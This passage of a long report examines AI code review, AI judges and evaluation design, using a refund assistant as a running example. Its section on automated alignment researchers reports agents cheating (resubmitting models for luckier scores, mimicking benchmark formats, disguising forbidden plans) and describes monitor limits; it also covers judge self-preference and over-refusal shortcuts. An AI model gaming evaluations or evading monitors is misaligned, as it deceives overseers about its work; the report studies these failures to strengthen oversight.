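GPT-5.4 may simply have been a better reviewer than Claude, rather than one that finds different errors. Its single review found 64 errors, as many as Claude's two reviews together. It is therefore fairer to compare the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews. On the 29 artefacts with no failed session, the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82. The mixed pair's lead was 4.1 percentage points, with an interval from −2.1 to 10.3, so the experiment doesn't show that mixing the models helped.

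The study has other weaknesses. It has a single author and has not been peer reviewed. The same-model reviews come from Song's earlier work, and their records contain no raw model output. Song excluded one run because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that created the files. Most of Claude's fresh-session reviews in the main comparison were in English, but the matching program looked for Korean keywords, so it may have missed some of what Claude found. The headline pairs were also among the best-performing. Across all combinations of runs, mixed pairs found 44.7% to 56.7% of the errors, and same-model pairs found 30.0% to 42.7%.

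The 14 points therefore justify a team running its own comparison, but they are a poor estimate of the result. The type of work may also matter. Claude's fresh sessions scored higher than GPT-5.4 on code (40.7% against 37.2%) but much lower on documents (24.5% against 42.1%), although Song didn't test either difference for significance.

### Is the other model different, or just better?

Sion and April found that a second provider's checker added nothing to a fresh session of the builder's model. This seems to contradict Song's result, but the outside model may have been the stronger reviewer in Song's experiment and the weaker one in Sion and April's. Neither study can separate the effect of the reviewer's ability from the effect of using a different model from the builder.

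One way to test whether a second model reviews better because it differs from the writer or because it is more capable is to have two models each write, then review both their own work and the other's. If each model reviews the other's work better than the other reviews its own, the difference between them helps. If one model reviews everything better, its greater ability is the more likely explanation.

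*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested all four combinations of Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 as writer and reviewer on 116 medium and hard programming-contest problems. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft and returned a final program, but couldn't run the code. The table shows how many of the final programs passed hidden tests.

| Who wrote the draft | No review | Reviewed by Claude | Reviewed by Codex |
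|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| Codex | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Claude reviewed both sets of drafts better than Codex did, so the reviewer's ability explains the pattern more simply than whether the reviewer and writer were different models. Xiang and colleagues caution that they can't fully separate the effect of which model reviewed which from the gap between the models' starting scores. Claude's drafts also had less left to fix.

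A review can also make a program worse. Codex repaired 3 of Claude's failing programs but broke 13 that worked, in one case by replacing a sound method with a complete rewrite. The instructions made this more likely, because the reviewer always had to submit a whole program and never had to decide first whether the draft needed changing. A reviewer that only reports faults leaves the program unchanged until someone confirms that the fault is real.

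Money might be better spent on the model that writes the draft than on the reviewer. A Codex draft with a Claude review cost about $0.44 per problem, while Claude working alone cost $0.23 and passed slightly more often. If Codex has to write the draft, its own review costs $0.12 and adds 12.9 points, while Claude's costs $0.25 and adds 18.1 points. These figures come from one pair of models on short, self-contained problems, and a reviewer that could run the code might do better.

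### Reviewing without the specification

Zietsman (2026) argues in *The Specification as Quality Gate* that the main problem is reviewing code without a specification. The reviewer can then only compare the code with itself, because it has no description of what the code is meant to do. Another vendor's model may make different errors, but it would still lack that description.

Zietsman's own experiments show that this claim is too strong. In one, Claude reviewed five Python functions with planted textbook bugs. It reviewed each function five times without a specification and found every bug every time. A model can also compare code with what it learned in training. Zietsman therefore narrowed the claim to rules that the code doesn't reveal, and planted five more bugs that each broke an industry rule. The table shows how many of five reviews found each bug.

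| What the broken rule covers | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Codex with GPT-5.4 | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve fuel for jet and piston aircraft | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| When the "gas day" starts in energy trading | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Which medical codes can be the main diagnosis | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The check digit in a ship's identity number | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Electricity billing | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

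In 19 of the 20 combinations, the five reviews either all found the bug or all missed it, so repeating a review would have gained almost nothing. Adding Codex to Claude wouldn't have helped, because they missed the same two bugs. Adding Gemini to Claude would have caught the fuel bug, but Gemini alone found as many bugs as the two together. Claude stated in all five reviews of the fuel bug that the swapped values were the official ones, which is worse than overlooking the error.

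Tests written from the rules caught all five bugs, though Zietsman knew where the bugs were when writing the tests. Ten planted bugs in two experiments can't show how often such errors occur in practice. Two of the four reviewers also ran on Anthropic models.

Song's results seem to point the other way. Withholding the original request from the reviewer raised F1 by 2.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, while GPT-5.4's score hardly changed. Song suggests that a reviewer given the request focuses on whether the work follows it and overlooks other faults. But Song didn't test these gains for significance, and the gain for Flash falls to 0.9 points if failed sessions count as reviews that found nothing.

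The two studies also dealt with different errors. Song's "request" was the prompt that produced the artefact, and a reviewer can spot many false facts or contradictions without it. A reviewer of the shop's refund function needs the policy, because the code doesn't show whether the 30 days should start at the order or the delivery. If a weaker model reviews the function, the shop could try a separate pass without the policy to look for other faults.

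The reviewer should get the policy from the policy's owner, not from the builder's code comments. In a preliminary run, Zietsman found that comments stating the rules had accidentally given the reviewer a specification. For the refund function, a comment such as "refunds run for 30 days from the order date" would give the reviewer the builder's misreading of the policy as its specification.

Zietsman recommends using tests to check a program's behaviour and AI review mainly to find structural problems, such as a half-finished move to a new design. That is risky, because the infrastructure company that GitLab describes found that architecture was one of its AI reviewers' weak spots. AI review can still catch textbook bugs cheaply when nobody has written a test for them.

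### Human review under pressure

A person is likely to miss different errors than a model would, but needs time to review the work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling the number of pull requests merged per engineer within a year. It analyses 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

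The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each had about twice as much to review. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many without a comment.

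An approval without comments doesn't prove that nobody read the change, since good code may need no comment. The share of changes that the company later reversed also fell slightly, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they acknowledge that these measures miss incidents and long-term maintenance problems. The results therefore don't show that the lighter review was safe.

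The evidence from public projects is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the open-source AI projects of 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, both before and after coding agents arrived. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower. This gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few very active contributors may have caused it.

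*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites Duma and colleagues, who found that many AI-generated pull requests get no review, and that people often steer the agent instead of examining its code independently. It also cites Zhong, Noei and colleagues, who found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more review rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. A study by He and colleagues found no such increase at their company. None of these figures measures how many faults the reviewers caught.

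Some developers conclude that people should stop reviewing code. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes the software company StrongDM, whose instructions to its agents forbid human review. Abolishing human review would lose little if reviewers mostly approve changes without reading them, but it would also remove the only reader who might know something the specification leaves out.

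### Trusting the machine's verdict

Perry and colleagues found that people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but trusted it more. Their experiment predates today's coding agents and concerned writing code, not reviewing it. Later studies cited by He and colleagues had mixed results. In one controlled experiment, developers who took over code written with AI had no more trouble maintaining it than code written without it. Other studies found that AI assistance weakened developers' understanding of their code, and that skill in checking AI output was still concentrated among experienced developers. These studies measured different things, so they neither confirm nor overturn the finding about misplaced confidence.

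Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it properly. In review, it makes the person likely to miss the same errors as the AI. Suppose an AI reviewer misses 30 of 100 errors, and an engineer would catch half of those 30 without seeing the AI's report, letting 15 through. If a clean report makes her read less carefully and she catches only a fifth, 24 get through. The review records would look the same in both cases, because she approved every change.

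One remedy is Ghanem's rule that the reviewer must form a view before seeing the AI's verdict. The shop can hide the AI's comments until she has recorded her findings and a provisional decision. Her opinion is then independent of the AI's, though she will sometimes duplicate its work by reporting a fault it has already found.

Seeded faults show whether reviewers are paying attention. Over three months, the shop could slip 40 faulty changes into the review queue and block them from reaching customers even if somebody approves them. If reviewers catch 26, their detection rate is 65%, with a 95% interval from about 50% to 78%. The shop should tell staff that it does this and use the results to adjust their workload, because reviewers who catch far fewer faults in busy weeks have too much to read.

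Smaller changes also help the reviewer. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so reviewers had longer pull requests to read as well as more of them. GitLab notes that agents tend to mix reorganisation, formatting and new behaviour in one large change, which hides the important parts. The shop could require its agent to submit each kind of change separately. A mechanical check can confirm that a formatting change does nothing else, so the engineer can focus on the change to the refund rule.

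Sion and April propose that people spend less time reading code. Before building starts, a person approves a "Verification Contract", which lists what the product must demonstrate for each requirement. At release, the person reads a report of what the checks confirmed, what they contradicted and what nobody tested. The contract grows with the number of requirements, not with the amount of code. But Sion and April haven't yet tested whether such a report leads to better decisions.

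### Choosing two reviews for the refund assistant

Suppose the shop can have each change reviewed twice. It collects 100 of its coding agent's past errors, which staff found without help from any of the reviewers, and adds 100 correct changes. It then tests a fresh session of the builder's model, another vendor's model and an engineer on this set. Every reviewer gets the policy, works without seeing the others' findings and reports faults without rewriting the code. The shop runs each model twice so that it can also compare pairs of reviews by the same model.

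| Pair of reviews | Found by the first | Added by the second | Total errors found | Correct changes wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, then another fresh session | 45 | 7 | 52 | 14 |
| Other vendor's model, run twice | 40 | 7 | 47 | 16 |
| Fresh session, then other vendor's model | 45 | 18 | 63 | 19 |
| Fresh session, then engineer | 45 | 22 | 67 | 12 |
| Other vendor's model, then engineer | 40 | 24 | 64 | 15 |

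In these invented results, the other vendor's model is the weaker reviewer on its own, but adding it to a fresh session helps more than adding a second fresh session. The mixed pair also beats both same-model pairs, so greater ability alone can't explain its lead.

The shop should still check whether the lead could be chance. Suppose that, of the 55 errors the first fresh session missed, the other vendor's model alone found 15, the second fresh session alone found 4, and both found 3. If the two were equally useful partners, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 2% of the time. The shop can reasonably choose the mixed pair for ordinary changes if staff have time to handle five more false alarms per 100 correct changes than two fresh sessions would produce.

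Raising the refund limit from €100 to €500 needs a person's approval anyway, so the engineer does one of the two reviews. The trial gives little reason to prefer either model for the other review, because results of 67 and 64 on 100 errors are too close to tell the models apart. The shop therefore uses the cheaper one. The engineer reads the change and the policy and records her decision before opening the model's findings.

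## Grading and retraining an AI product with AI

A code reviewer's mistake affects one change, but an AI judge's mistake can affect every later version of a product, because developers use the judge's grades to choose prompts and training examples. If the shop's refund assistant misreads "receipt" as the purchase date, a judge that does the same would overrate the assistant and help train it to keep making the mistake.

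### How grades shape the next version

An AI judge receives the customer's request, the assistant's reply and a grading guide. It may grade one reply at a time, say from one to five, or compare two replies and choose the better one. In a comparison, the order of the replies can change the result. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had three models compare pairs of news summaries. When they swapped the order, GPT-4 chose the other summary 25% of the time, GPT-3.5 58% and Llama 2 89%. Newer judges may be more consistent, but a team can easily run each comparison in both orders and record a tie if the judge's choice changes.

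To choose a prompt, the shop can run each candidate on the same few hundred requests and keep the one with the best average grade. To make training data, it can have the assistant write several replies to each request and train the next version on the reply the judge prefers. It can then compare the new version's grades with the old one's to decide whether to switch.

Suppose the shop has corrected the assistant's instructions, but 30% of its replies about slow deliveries still count from the purchase date. The assistant writes two replies to each request. When exactly one of them is wrong, the judge picks the wrong one 70% of the time. If *p* is the share of wrong replies before training, the share in the training data is

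*p*² + 2*p*(1 − *p*) × 0.7.

The *p*² term covers pairs in which both replies are wrong, and the rest of the formula covers pairs in which only one is wrong. If *p* is 30%, then 38% of the training examples are wrong. If each new version makes the mistake as often as it appears in the training data, four more rounds raise the share to 48%, 58%, 68% and 76%. The judge's grades also rise in every round, so the shop would think the product was steadily improving.

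A grading scheme can also reward a shortcut, as Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) found in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. In one of their experiments at Anthropic, AI agents trained a small model to score higher on HarmBench, which tests whether a model refuses harmful requests. Methods that made the model refuse too many harmless requests closed 80.1% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 28.6% for methods that avoided this. Judging by the HarmBench score alone would have favored the methods that caused too many refusals, but the researchers had expected this shortcut and used a separate check to reject them.

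### Do judges prefer their own answers?

In an early test of self-preference, Panickssery and colleagues took 1,000 articles from each of two news collections and had each model choose between its own summary and one by another model or a person. A model that chooses its own summary isn't necessarily being unfair, since it may write better summaries. But if, for example, GPT-4 chose its own over GPT-3.5's 70% of the time, and GPT-3.5 chose its own over GPT-4's 60% of the time, they couldn't both be right. For every pair of models, the two rates added up to more than 100%.

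The researchers suspected that models favour their own text because they recognise it. GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from those of others with 73.5% accuracy. After training on 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 exceeded 90%, and the trained models that were better at recognising their own text also tended to prefer it more strongly. In another test, the researchers labelled each summary with its author and sometimes swapped the labels. On one collection, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary carried their own name. The labels made no clear difference on the other collection or for Llama 2, so the evidence suggests but does not establish that recognition causes the preference.

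#### Separating bias from better answers

News summaries have no answer key, so it is hard to tell when a judge's preference for its own summaries is deserved. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used mathematics, factual questions and programming tasks instead. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models. The researchers separated deserved from undeserved preference by looking at cases where exactly one of the two answers was right.

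When Qwen2.5-72B, the strongest judge, chose its own answer to a mathematics problem, that answer was right 97% of the time. But when its own answer was the wrong one, it still chose it 86% of the time. Both figures are possible because a strong model's answer is rarely the wrong one. Suppose a judge's own answer is right in 95 of 100 disputed cases, and it chooses its own answer in all 95 and in four of the other five. Then 95 of its 99 votes for itself are correct, but it has missed four of its five errors. A team that uses a judge to find the builder's mistakes needs it to get those five cases right.

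A judge might pick its own wrong answer because it is biased towards its own output, or because the question is too hard for it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) added a control to separate these two causes. It replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and repeated the comparison. If difficulty is the cause, the judge should choose the other model's wrong answer about as often as its own.

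Across 37,448 comparisons, this uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the individual results were no longer statistically significant. The remaining 10.4% was unevenly spread, as this selection shows.

| Judge and task | Chance of choosing its own worse answer | Difference from choosing another model's worse answer | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
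| Llama 3.3 70B, factual questions | 65.4% | +23.3 points | 58 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, factual questions | 62.0% | +19.3 points | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 54.1% | +20.0 points | 20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, factual questions | 35.5% | +0.3 points | 145 |
| Gemma 2 9B, factual questions | 33.9% | −5.9 points | 119 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 47.2% | −22.8 points | 104 |

Only the large models in the table favoured their own factual answers. The strongest models made few errors on these questions, so one estimate rests on only 20 cases. On one of the news collections from the 2024 study, GPT-4 was harder on its own worse summaries than on another model's. This weakens the original finding, although GPT-5 decided which summaries were worse, so the result depends on another AI judge.

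The judges may still be unreliable despite the 89.6%. If a judge approves a wrong refusal, the customer loses her refund whether the judge was biased or unsure. But the remedy depends on the cause. Hiding who wrote a reply might reduce favouritism, but it won't help a judge that can't work out the right answer. The shop should give such a judge the delivery date and the policy owner's decision on similar cases.

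Another possible remedy is to have the judge reason step by step before giving its verdict. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that this reduced the preference for wrong answers, and that models trained for long reasoning improved the most. Roytburg and colleagues got inconsistent results with the stricter control, and reasoning seemed to increase self-preference in Qwen models. A team can try step-by-step reasoning, but should measure the effect on its own judge.

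### Judges related to the product

The shop might try to avoid the problem by using a judge from another vendor. Goel and colleagues tested whether judges also favour other models whose answers resemble their own. They gave 39 models 8,707 difficult questions in both multiple-choice and free-response form. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and, with CAPA, its similarity to each judge. Nine judges marked the free-response answers right or wrong without seeing the correct answers.

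All nine judges gave higher scores to models more like themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. Some of that correlation reflects accuracy, since good models tend to resemble good judges. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 and was still statistically significant for every judge.

Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct, while Llama 3.1 70B marked 67% of them as correct. Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice form, scoring 51% to Qwen2.5-72B's 41%. A likely explanation is that a judge without the correct answer relies on what it would have answered, so it accepts mistakes it would make itself. Using a judge from another vendor may therefore help less if frontier models' errors are becoming more alike.

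A judge can also be related to a product through the training data. Suppose the shop builds its assistant on another vendor's open model, trains it on replies written by a Claude model, and then uses Claude as the judge. The assistant has learned to write like its judge, even though the two come from different makers.

*Preference Leakage* (2025) calls the resulting bias "preference leakage". It studies cases where the judge and the model that writes the training data are the same model, where one derives from the other, and where both belong to the same family. In experiments with several models and benchmarks, judges favoured products trained on data from these related models. The paper describes this bias as harder to detect than previously known ones. The shop therefore needs to record which model wrote its training examples, as well as which model the product runs on.

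### Correcting a pass rate

An unbiased judge still makes mistakes, and those mistakes affect the pass rate it reports. Let *t* be the true share of good answers and *q* the share the judge passes. Let *r* be the share of good answers it passes, and *s* the share of bad answers it fails. The answers it passes are the good ones it recognises plus the bad ones it misses:

*q* = *tr* + (1 − *t*)(1 − *s*).

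Solving for the true share gives

*t* = (*q* + *s* − 1) ÷ (*r* + *s* − 1).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, to AI judges. The correction matters most when a judge misses more of one product's errors than another's. In this example, two assistants are equally good, but the judge approves more of A's bad replies than B's.

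| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| True share of good replies | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| Good replies the judge passes (*r*) | 98% | 98% |
| Bad replies the judge fails (*s*) | 50% | 80% |
| Pass rate the judge reports (*q*) | 90% | 85% |

The shop would probably choose A, although it is no better than B. After the correction, both come to 83.3% (0.40 ÷ 0.48 for A and 0.65 ÷ 0.78 for B).

The shop has to measure *r* and *s* separately for each assistant. If it measured them on A and used the same values for B, B's corrected rate would be 0.35 ÷ 0.48, or 73%, and the correction would widen the false gap from 5 points to 10. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that reusing the values assumes the judge makes errors at the same rates on every product. Self-preference and preference leakage are reasons to doubt that assumption.

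#### Estimating the judge's error rates

Staff estimate *r* and *s* by labeling a random sample of each assistant's replies as good or bad without seeing the judge's verdicts. Suppose they label 300 replies from A and find 250 good and 50 bad. The judge passes 245 of the good ones and fails 25 of the bad ones. The estimate of *r* is then 98%, with a 95% interval from about 95% to 99%. The estimate of *s* is 50%, with a wider interval, from 37% to 63%, because the sample contains so few bad replies.

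The sample must include replies that the judge passed, or *s* will appear to be 100%.

These uncertainties carry over to the corrected rate. If the judge grades *n* other replies, and the labelled sample has *g* good and *b* bad ones, the standard error is approximately

√[*q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + *t*²*r*(1 − *r*)/*g* + (1 − *t*)²*s*(1 − *s*)/*b*] ÷ (*r* + *s* − 1).

With 1,000 replies graded by the judge, A's corrected rate is 83.3% plus or minus 6.9 points. With a labelled sample of the same size, B's margin is 4.1 points. A's margin is wider mainly because its judge is worse at telling good replies from bad, which makes *r* + *s* − 1 smaller and magnifies every error. When *r* + *s* equals 1, the judge passes good and bad replies equally often, and no correction can recover the true rate.

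In this example, the shop would do better to ignore the judge. The 300 human labels alone put A at 83.3% plus or minus 4.2 points, a smaller margin than the correction gives. But it can do better still by combining the two sources. A method called PPI++, which *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* also examines, starts with the share that people labelled good, *h*, and adjusts it:

estimate = *h* + λ(*q* − *q*ₕ).

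Here *q*ₕ is the judge's pass rate on the replies people labelled, and λ is a weight chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. The judge's leniency affects *q* and *q*ₕ equally, so on average it cancels out. For A, this reduces the margin from 4.2 to about 3.6 points. The correction with *r* and *s* is more useful when the labelled replies aren't a random sample of ordinary requests, for instance because staff collected extra bad ones to measure *s*. Those extra replies must still resemble the bad ones that customers receive.

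The shop also has to measure *s* again after training on the judge's grades. Suppose the old version gave 100 bad replies, and the judge caught 80 of them. Training removes 60 of the 80 bad replies the judge caught, but only 5 of the 20 it missed. The judge now catches 20 of the remaining 35, so *s* has fallen from 80% to 57%, although the judge hasn't changed. Using the old value would make the new version look better than it is.

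### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Screening the training data may not always keep a judge's or builder's errors out of the next version. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up a trait from data with no visible connection to that trait, an effect known as subliminal learning. In one version of the experiment, described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), researchers told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats, had it continue sequences of numbers, and then trained a student model on its output. The student sometimes named cats as its favourite animal, although nothing in the data mentioned them.

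The effect depends on the teacher and the student sharing a base model. One possible explanation is that the instruction about cats slightly changes all of the teacher's probabilities, including those for numbers. A student that starts from the same weights can most easily match the numbers by changing in the same direction, so it also picks up the preference for cats. A different model would match the numbers through different changes, which need not produce that preference.

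Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also showed it in Qwen2.5-7B. Schrodi and colleagues later found it in Gemma 3 4B, so it isn't limited to one vendor. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. That explanation is hard to test on the GPT models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its training service works. Even if it is right, the effect could matter to small teams, since many use LoRA to save money.

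The shop could create the same conditions by accident. Suppose its current assistant, still running on instructions based on a misreading of "receipt", writes made-up addresses and order numbers to train a new version of the same model. Staff who screened the data for refund errors would find none. The finding about a liking for cats doesn't establish that a misread policy would spread in the same way, but the shop can test for it. It could train a second copy on similar data from an unrelated model, then compare how the two copies handle refunds for slow deliveries.

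### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported a large experiment in which AI agents improved the behaviour of other models. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and worked on one of ten problems:

- sycophancy, or agreeing with a user who is wrong
- jailbreaks, in which a user disguises a harmful request
- prompt injection
- power seeking
- deception
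- hallucination
- social bias
- privacy violations
- reward hacking
- hiding uncertainty

Five agents worked in parallel on each problem for up to 48 hours, training small open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each agent read the research literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour and received a score. It could see the other agents' results and build on their code.

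#### How the researchers judged success

Each problem had three to five benchmarks for the agents to improve. For each one, the researchers calculated the share of the gap to a perfect score that a method closed:

(new score − original score) ÷ (1 − original score).

A model that went from 40% to 70% on a benchmark had closed half the gap to 100%. The overall score was the geometric mean of the shares closed on each benchmark, so a method that improved some benchmarks but left one unchanged scored zero. The researchers also rejected methods that significantly reduced performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

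Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the problem. On all ten problems, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The gains largely held when the researchers applied the selected methods to models up to 4.7 times larger.

The agents also outscored 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours to propose each method. The contest was unequal because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' best result came from about 150 scored attempts. The paper presents the agents' performance as evidence that they can supply promising methods for people to refine.

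#### What kept the evaluation separate

Claude Opus 4.6 had helped to debug its own evaluations, but here the agents couldn't modify the evaluator. They handed in a trained model, and a separate program tested it and returned only total scores. The held-out data belonged to a different user account, and the agents had no permission to read it. Before training, each agent had to describe its method in a short paper that it couldn't change once the results were in. A monitor read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model. The evaluator scored only code that the monitor had approved.

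These barriers mattered because some agents tried to cheat. The researchers confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping for a luckier score. Others imitated a benchmark's format in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan. One resubmission reached the top three for its problem, but none of the methods in the final results involved confirmed cheating.

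The 2.4% is a minimum, since Claude Opus 4.8 was monitoring agents that also ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and both could apply the same standard of what is acceptable. The researchers add that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that one that tried harder might tamper with the scoring.

The check on general abilities was also too loose to detect a moderate loss, though it could detect a collapse. Scores for following instructions fell on all ten problems, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them, but the method passed because each drop was within the margin of error.

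#### An evaluation that became a target

The researchers used the held-out benchmark to choose among the leading methods for further testing, so it could no longer provide an independent test of the winners. They tested the winners with Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor invents scenarios and tries to provoke bad behaviour over several turns. They had not selected any method on its Petri score, and the winners did better than the untrained models on almost every problem. Claude Sonnet 4.6 both ran the conversations and graded them, so the test still relied on the Claude family.

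In a later experiment, the target was a better score on Petri. Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, which hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best result closed 65% of the gap on Petri with only about 2,400 training examples. The released model closed 72%.

The result is impressive but less certain than those for the small models. The 65% is the highest of more than 50 scores on the test the agent was trying to do better on, so luck probably contributed. The researchers caution that the result covers only the ten problems, not overall alignment.

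In another of their experiments, agents worked on a single prompt-injection benchmark and closed 70.9% of the gap on it. On two similar benchmarks the agents hadn't seen, the same method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and worsened the results on the other. Without those separate tests, anyone reading the results would have thought that the agents had largely solved the problem.

### Protecting the shop's evaluation

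The shop needs some grades that don't come from a model. It can build an anchor set, a fixed collection of conversations that people have labelled, and use it to check the judge before every round of training. A random sample will contain few requests that involve slow deliveries, so the shop should add more of them and report their results separately. It should also keep the anchor set out of the training data. When the refund policy changes, staff have to relabel the affected cases.

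The size of the set depends on how many bad replies it needs. To estimate an *s* of about 80% to within 10 points, the shop needs roughly 62 bad replies. If one reply in six is bad, staff will find that many by labelling about 370. If only one in fifty is bad, they must label about 3,100, so measuring the judge takes more labelling as the product improves.

It also helps to use a judge that isn't from the same model family as the builder, the product's base model or the model that wrote the training data. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites work by Pombal and colleagues that found judges favor output from their own model family even when they follow a detailed grading guide. But the judge still has to be good at the task. In experiments by Chen, Wei and colleagues, models that answered more accurately were usually better judges, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.90.

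To check for family bias, the shop can have two judges from different model families each grade two assistants, one from each family. Suppose judge A passes 90% of assistant A's replies and 84% of assistant B's, while judge B passes 85% and 88%. Judge A rates assistant A 6 points higher, and judge B rates assistant B 3 points higher. If both judges favour their own family equally, the bias is 4.5 points and assistant A is really 1.5 points better. The biases may differ, so the shop should check the result against the anchor set.

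Good overall agreement with human labels isn't enough either. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that three of the four judges it compared favoured longer responses. According to the paper, a single figure for agreement with people can hide such differences between judges. The shop should therefore measure the judge's agreement with its staff separately for long and short replies, and for refusals and approvals.

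Finally, the shop should keep one set of conversations that it never uses to choose anything. Suppose it tries 50 prompts, all of which produce good replies 80% of the time, and tests each on its own sample of 200 conversations. The best one will score about 86% by chance alone. If the shop then runs that prompt on the reserved conversations and has people grade the replies, the score should be close to 80%. If it adjusts the prompt because of that result, it will need new conversations to test the next version.

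## Outside assessment and the decision to release

Before the shop releases its refund assistant, it will have test results, reviews and grades from several checkers. Someone other than the coding agent still has to judge whether this evidence is enough.

### A contract fixed before building starts

Sion and April give a human a separate role alongside the builder and the checker. The human decides beforehand what the checker's evidence must show, and afterwards decides whether that evidence is good enough. The builder's own tests never count as evidence by themselves.

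The human's first task is to approve the Verification Contract, which lists the guarantees for each requirement and the evidence needed to demonstrate each guarantee before release, including methods and thresholds. Each guarantee is a claim that a test could prove false. An agent may draft the contract, but a person must approve it before any code exists, so that the builder can't adjust the claims to fit what it has built.

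A short contract for the refund assistant might look like this.

| Requirement | Guarantee | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Return window | The assistant grants a request made up to 30 calendar days after the carrier records delivery, and refuses a later one | Correct decisions on all 30 cases that the head of customer service answered; no failure of the transit-time rule in 10,000 generated requests; no surviving mutants except equivalent ones |
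| Payment limit | The assistant never pays more than €500 on one order without staff approval | Tests on either side of €500, with repeated and simultaneous requests; totals read from the payment records |
| Replies | At least 90% of all replies, and at least 90% of refusals, are accurate and courteous | Staff grades for 400 random replies, given without sight of the AI judge's grades; the lower end of both 95% intervals at 90% or more |
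| Open question | Which date counts when an order arrives in two parcels? | A decision by the head of customer service |

The head of customer service can judge the guarantees without knowing what a mutant is. An engineer who doesn't work on the assistant can choose the evidence. Once both have signed, nobody can quietly lower the 90% threshold to 85% in the week before the launch.

### The report at the end

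The checker then writes an assurance report, which marks each requirement as verified, partially verified, violated or not verified. The report also describes how strong the evidence is and what nobody tested. Sion and April leave out an overall score because they know of no sound way to combine such different kinds of evidence into one number.

| Requirement | Status | Evidence | Not tested |
|---|---|---|---|
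| Return window | Verified | 30 of 30 cases correct; no failures in 10,000 generated requests; no surviving mutants | Orders in two parcels |
| Payment limit | Violated | A customer sent two €300 requests for one €700 order at the same moment, and the assistant paid both | Requests during a payment system failure |
| Replies | Partially verified | 376 of 400 replies acceptable (94%, interval 91% to 96%); all 12 refusals acceptable, but the interval starts at 76% | Whether refusals reach the 90% threshold |

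The report recommends blocking the release. A single pass rate would have hidden the reason, because one failed test among thousands barely changes the rate. The gap in the last row is easy to close. If staff grade 23 more refusals and find nothing wrong, the interval for refusals will start at 90%.

The manager can wait for a repair, or release the assistant with payments switched off so that it recommends refunds and staff pay them. Either way, she is deciding about a specific fault, and the report becomes a record of what she knew when she decided.

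Sion and April expect the contract to change after release. Suppose a customer complains that the carrier recorded a delivery when it had only left the parcel at a depot. Every test correctly used the carrier's record, because the contract assumed it was accurate. The complaint shows that this assumption was wrong, and the head of customer service has to decide what should count as delivery.

Nobody has yet tried the whole arrangement. In Sion and April's experiment, the checkers worked directly from the specification and produced no contracts or reports.

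### Assurance cases

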